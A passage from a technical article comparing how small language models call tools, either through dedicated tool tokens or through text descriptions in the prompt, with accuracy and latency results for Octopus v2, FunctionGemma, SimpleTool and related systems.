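| GPT-4, all descriptions in the prompt | 98.6% | |
| GPT-3.5, all descriptions in the prompt | 97.1% | 1.18 s |
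| Llama 7B, five retrieved descriptions | 68.1% | 13.46 s |

The accuracies reported in *Octopus v2* are consistent with one mistake by its model and three by GPT-4 on a test of 210 queries, which is limited evidence for the paper's claim that its model is better. Google's Gemini generated both the training and the test queries, which favours Octopus because it was trained on queries from the same source. The times for GPT-3.5 include any delays in OpenAI's service. The result still showed that a model small enough for a phone could learn a fixed set of functions almost perfectly. On an ordinary Android phone, a compressed version took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds per call.

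The training data included queries irrelevant to the functions, but the test used only relevant ones, so it didn't measure needless calls. Making several calls at once or using one call's result in another required about 4,000 examples per function.

### What it costs to add a tool

A developer who gives a tool its own token has to train that token before the model can use it. *Octopus v2* puts the cost of generating 1,000 examples at about two US cents per function, but the developer also has to check the examples, train the model, test it again and distribute the new weights. With ToolkenGPT, training changes only the new token's embedding row. A description in the prompt needs none of these steps, and a customer can write one without access to the model's weights.

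But a model can't always use a tool just because it has read the description. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, tested Google's FunctionGemma, which has only 270 million parameters. This model reads function descriptions in the prompt, then writes the chosen function's name and arguments as text between special tokens. They gave it 15 phone functions, most of which it hadn't been trained on, such as taking a screenshot or sending a text message.

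| Version | New functions | Google's original functions |
|---|---|---|
| General FunctionGemma | 29.3% | 58.8% |
| Google's version for phones | 17.2% | 90.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the new functions | 76.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 76.5% | 82.3% |

These scores require an exact match for every name and argument. The version fine-tuned on the new functions always chose the right ones, and its errors were harmless and mostly consisted of omitting settings for which the phone has a safe default. The training and test queries came from the same synthetic source, which probably helped.

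Google's phone version did worse on the new functions than the general model did. It had been trained on seven kinds of task and tended to produce familiar calls even when the prompt included the right function. For a model this small, describing a function in the prompt was evidently not enough without training. Larger models need such training less. On the dataset with Google's original functions, *SimpleTool* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy of 83.7% for Qwen3 4B and 58.0% for FunctionGemma, both without specialised training.

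Long prompts are also slow to process on a phone. In Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's demonstration app, a request took about 13 seconds, and nine of those seconds passed before the phone ran any function. That is much longer than the time reported for Octopus, even though Octopus's model has about seven times as many parameters. The phones and software differed, so the prompt's length may explain only part of the difference.

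### SimpleTool: text names, written in parallel

SimpleTool, by Shi and colleagues, also reduces the delay, but does so by having the model write the parts of a call at the same time. It keeps descriptions in the prompt and function names as text, and uses one special token to mark the place for the function's name and up to six others for the arguments. The program makes several copies of the prompt, adds a different one of these tokens to each, and has the model complete them in parallel. The copies share the stored computation for the prompt, so they add little work.

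A normal call might take 30 tokens, including brackets, quotation marks and argument names. SimpleTool generates the function's name and each argument in parallel, so if they need four, two and six tokens, it finishes after six steps. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in steps, because the model still has to read the prompt. On models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, calls were typically three to six times faster. A compressed version of Qwen3 4B took a median of 61 milliseconds per call on a consumer graphics card, fast enough to control a game character about 16 times a second.

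In this design the program, rather than the model, inserts the tokens that mark each part of the call. Like control codes, they steer the model towards a particular part without classifying anything. The model does predict one other special token, which indicates that an argument isn't needed.

Writing the parts in parallel also means that no argument can depend on the name the model has chosen. If x is the prompt, f the function and a_1 and a_2 its arguments, an ordinary model uses

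p(f | x) p(a_1 | x, f) p(a_2 | x, f, a_1)

while SimpleTool uses

p(f | x) p(a_1 | x) p(a_2 | x)

The parts usually agree because they share the prompt. But "Remind me to call Mum at seven" could suggest a calendar entry or a phone call, so one copy might write the calendar function's name while another writes a phone number. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with arguments that depend on each other, such as a file and a line number, and suggest writing such arguments as a single part.

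Average accuracy rose by about three points over the original Qwen models, which apparently lacked the same extra function-calling training. The gain was also uneven across tests. For Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 84.5% on phone functions but fell on all three parts of a widely used function-calling benchmark, in one case from 94.6% to 89.9%.

Shi and colleagues also compared a 0.5B SimpleTool model with FunctionGemma on calling phone functions. After specialised training, SimpleTool scored 86.2% against FunctionGemma's 85.0%. That lead is uncertain, because Rezagholizadeh and Samiee measured 90.3% for Google's phone version of FunctionGemma on a different selection from the same dataset. SimpleTool's speed advantage is clearer for the slowest calls. Nine out of ten calls finished within 75 milliseconds with SimpleTool and within 140 milliseconds with FunctionGemma.

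### What current systems use

Today, the prompt usually describes each tool, and a call gives the tool's name and arguments as text. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee call this design standard in commercial APIs, but that only describes what customers send and receive, and companies could use other tokens internally. The evidence for open models is more direct. Qwen3 8B, FunctionGemma and VoiceChat all mark calls with special tokens and write tool names as text.

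In these models, a special token therefore signals the decision to call a tool, and ordinary words specify which one. This division makes sense because the choice between calling and answering is the same for every customer, while the available tools vary. A bank's assistant and a hospital's can use the same call delimiter with different tools.

Two of the original reasons for tool tokens are also weaker now. Hao and colleagues' models could read only 2,048 tokens, which limited one of their comparisons to 30 tools with examples. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B has a context window of a million tokens. Developers can also reuse the computation for a fixed list of tools, as SimpleTool does, instead of having the model process the descriptions again for every request.

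Choosing the tool is also no longer the hardest part of many tests, and a token for each tool would do little to prevent wrong arguments. Across Shi and colleagues' benchmarks, the original Qwen models chose the right function about 90% to 93% of the time but got the whole call right only 71% to 83% of the time. VoiceChat and the fine-tuned FunctionGemma showed the same pattern.

Text also lets a developer change the format without training. *GhostShell* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "function token" to mean a piece of XML that names a robot's action and is several ordinary tokens long, rather than a vocabulary entry. The nesting of the XML shows which actions should happen together, and the robot can start moving before the model has finished writing. In one comparison, the robot completed all 15 tasks with this format and six with the models' built-in function calling.

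A model that writes tool names as ordinary text can name a tool that doesn't exist. In Hao and colleagues' household test, 74% of the prompted model's plans used valid actions and objects throughout, compared with 100% for ToolkenGPT. A program can prevent invalid names by allowing only the listed ones in that part of the call. Tool tokens still suit a device with a few fixed functions and little computing power, which is the case *Octopus v2* was designed for.
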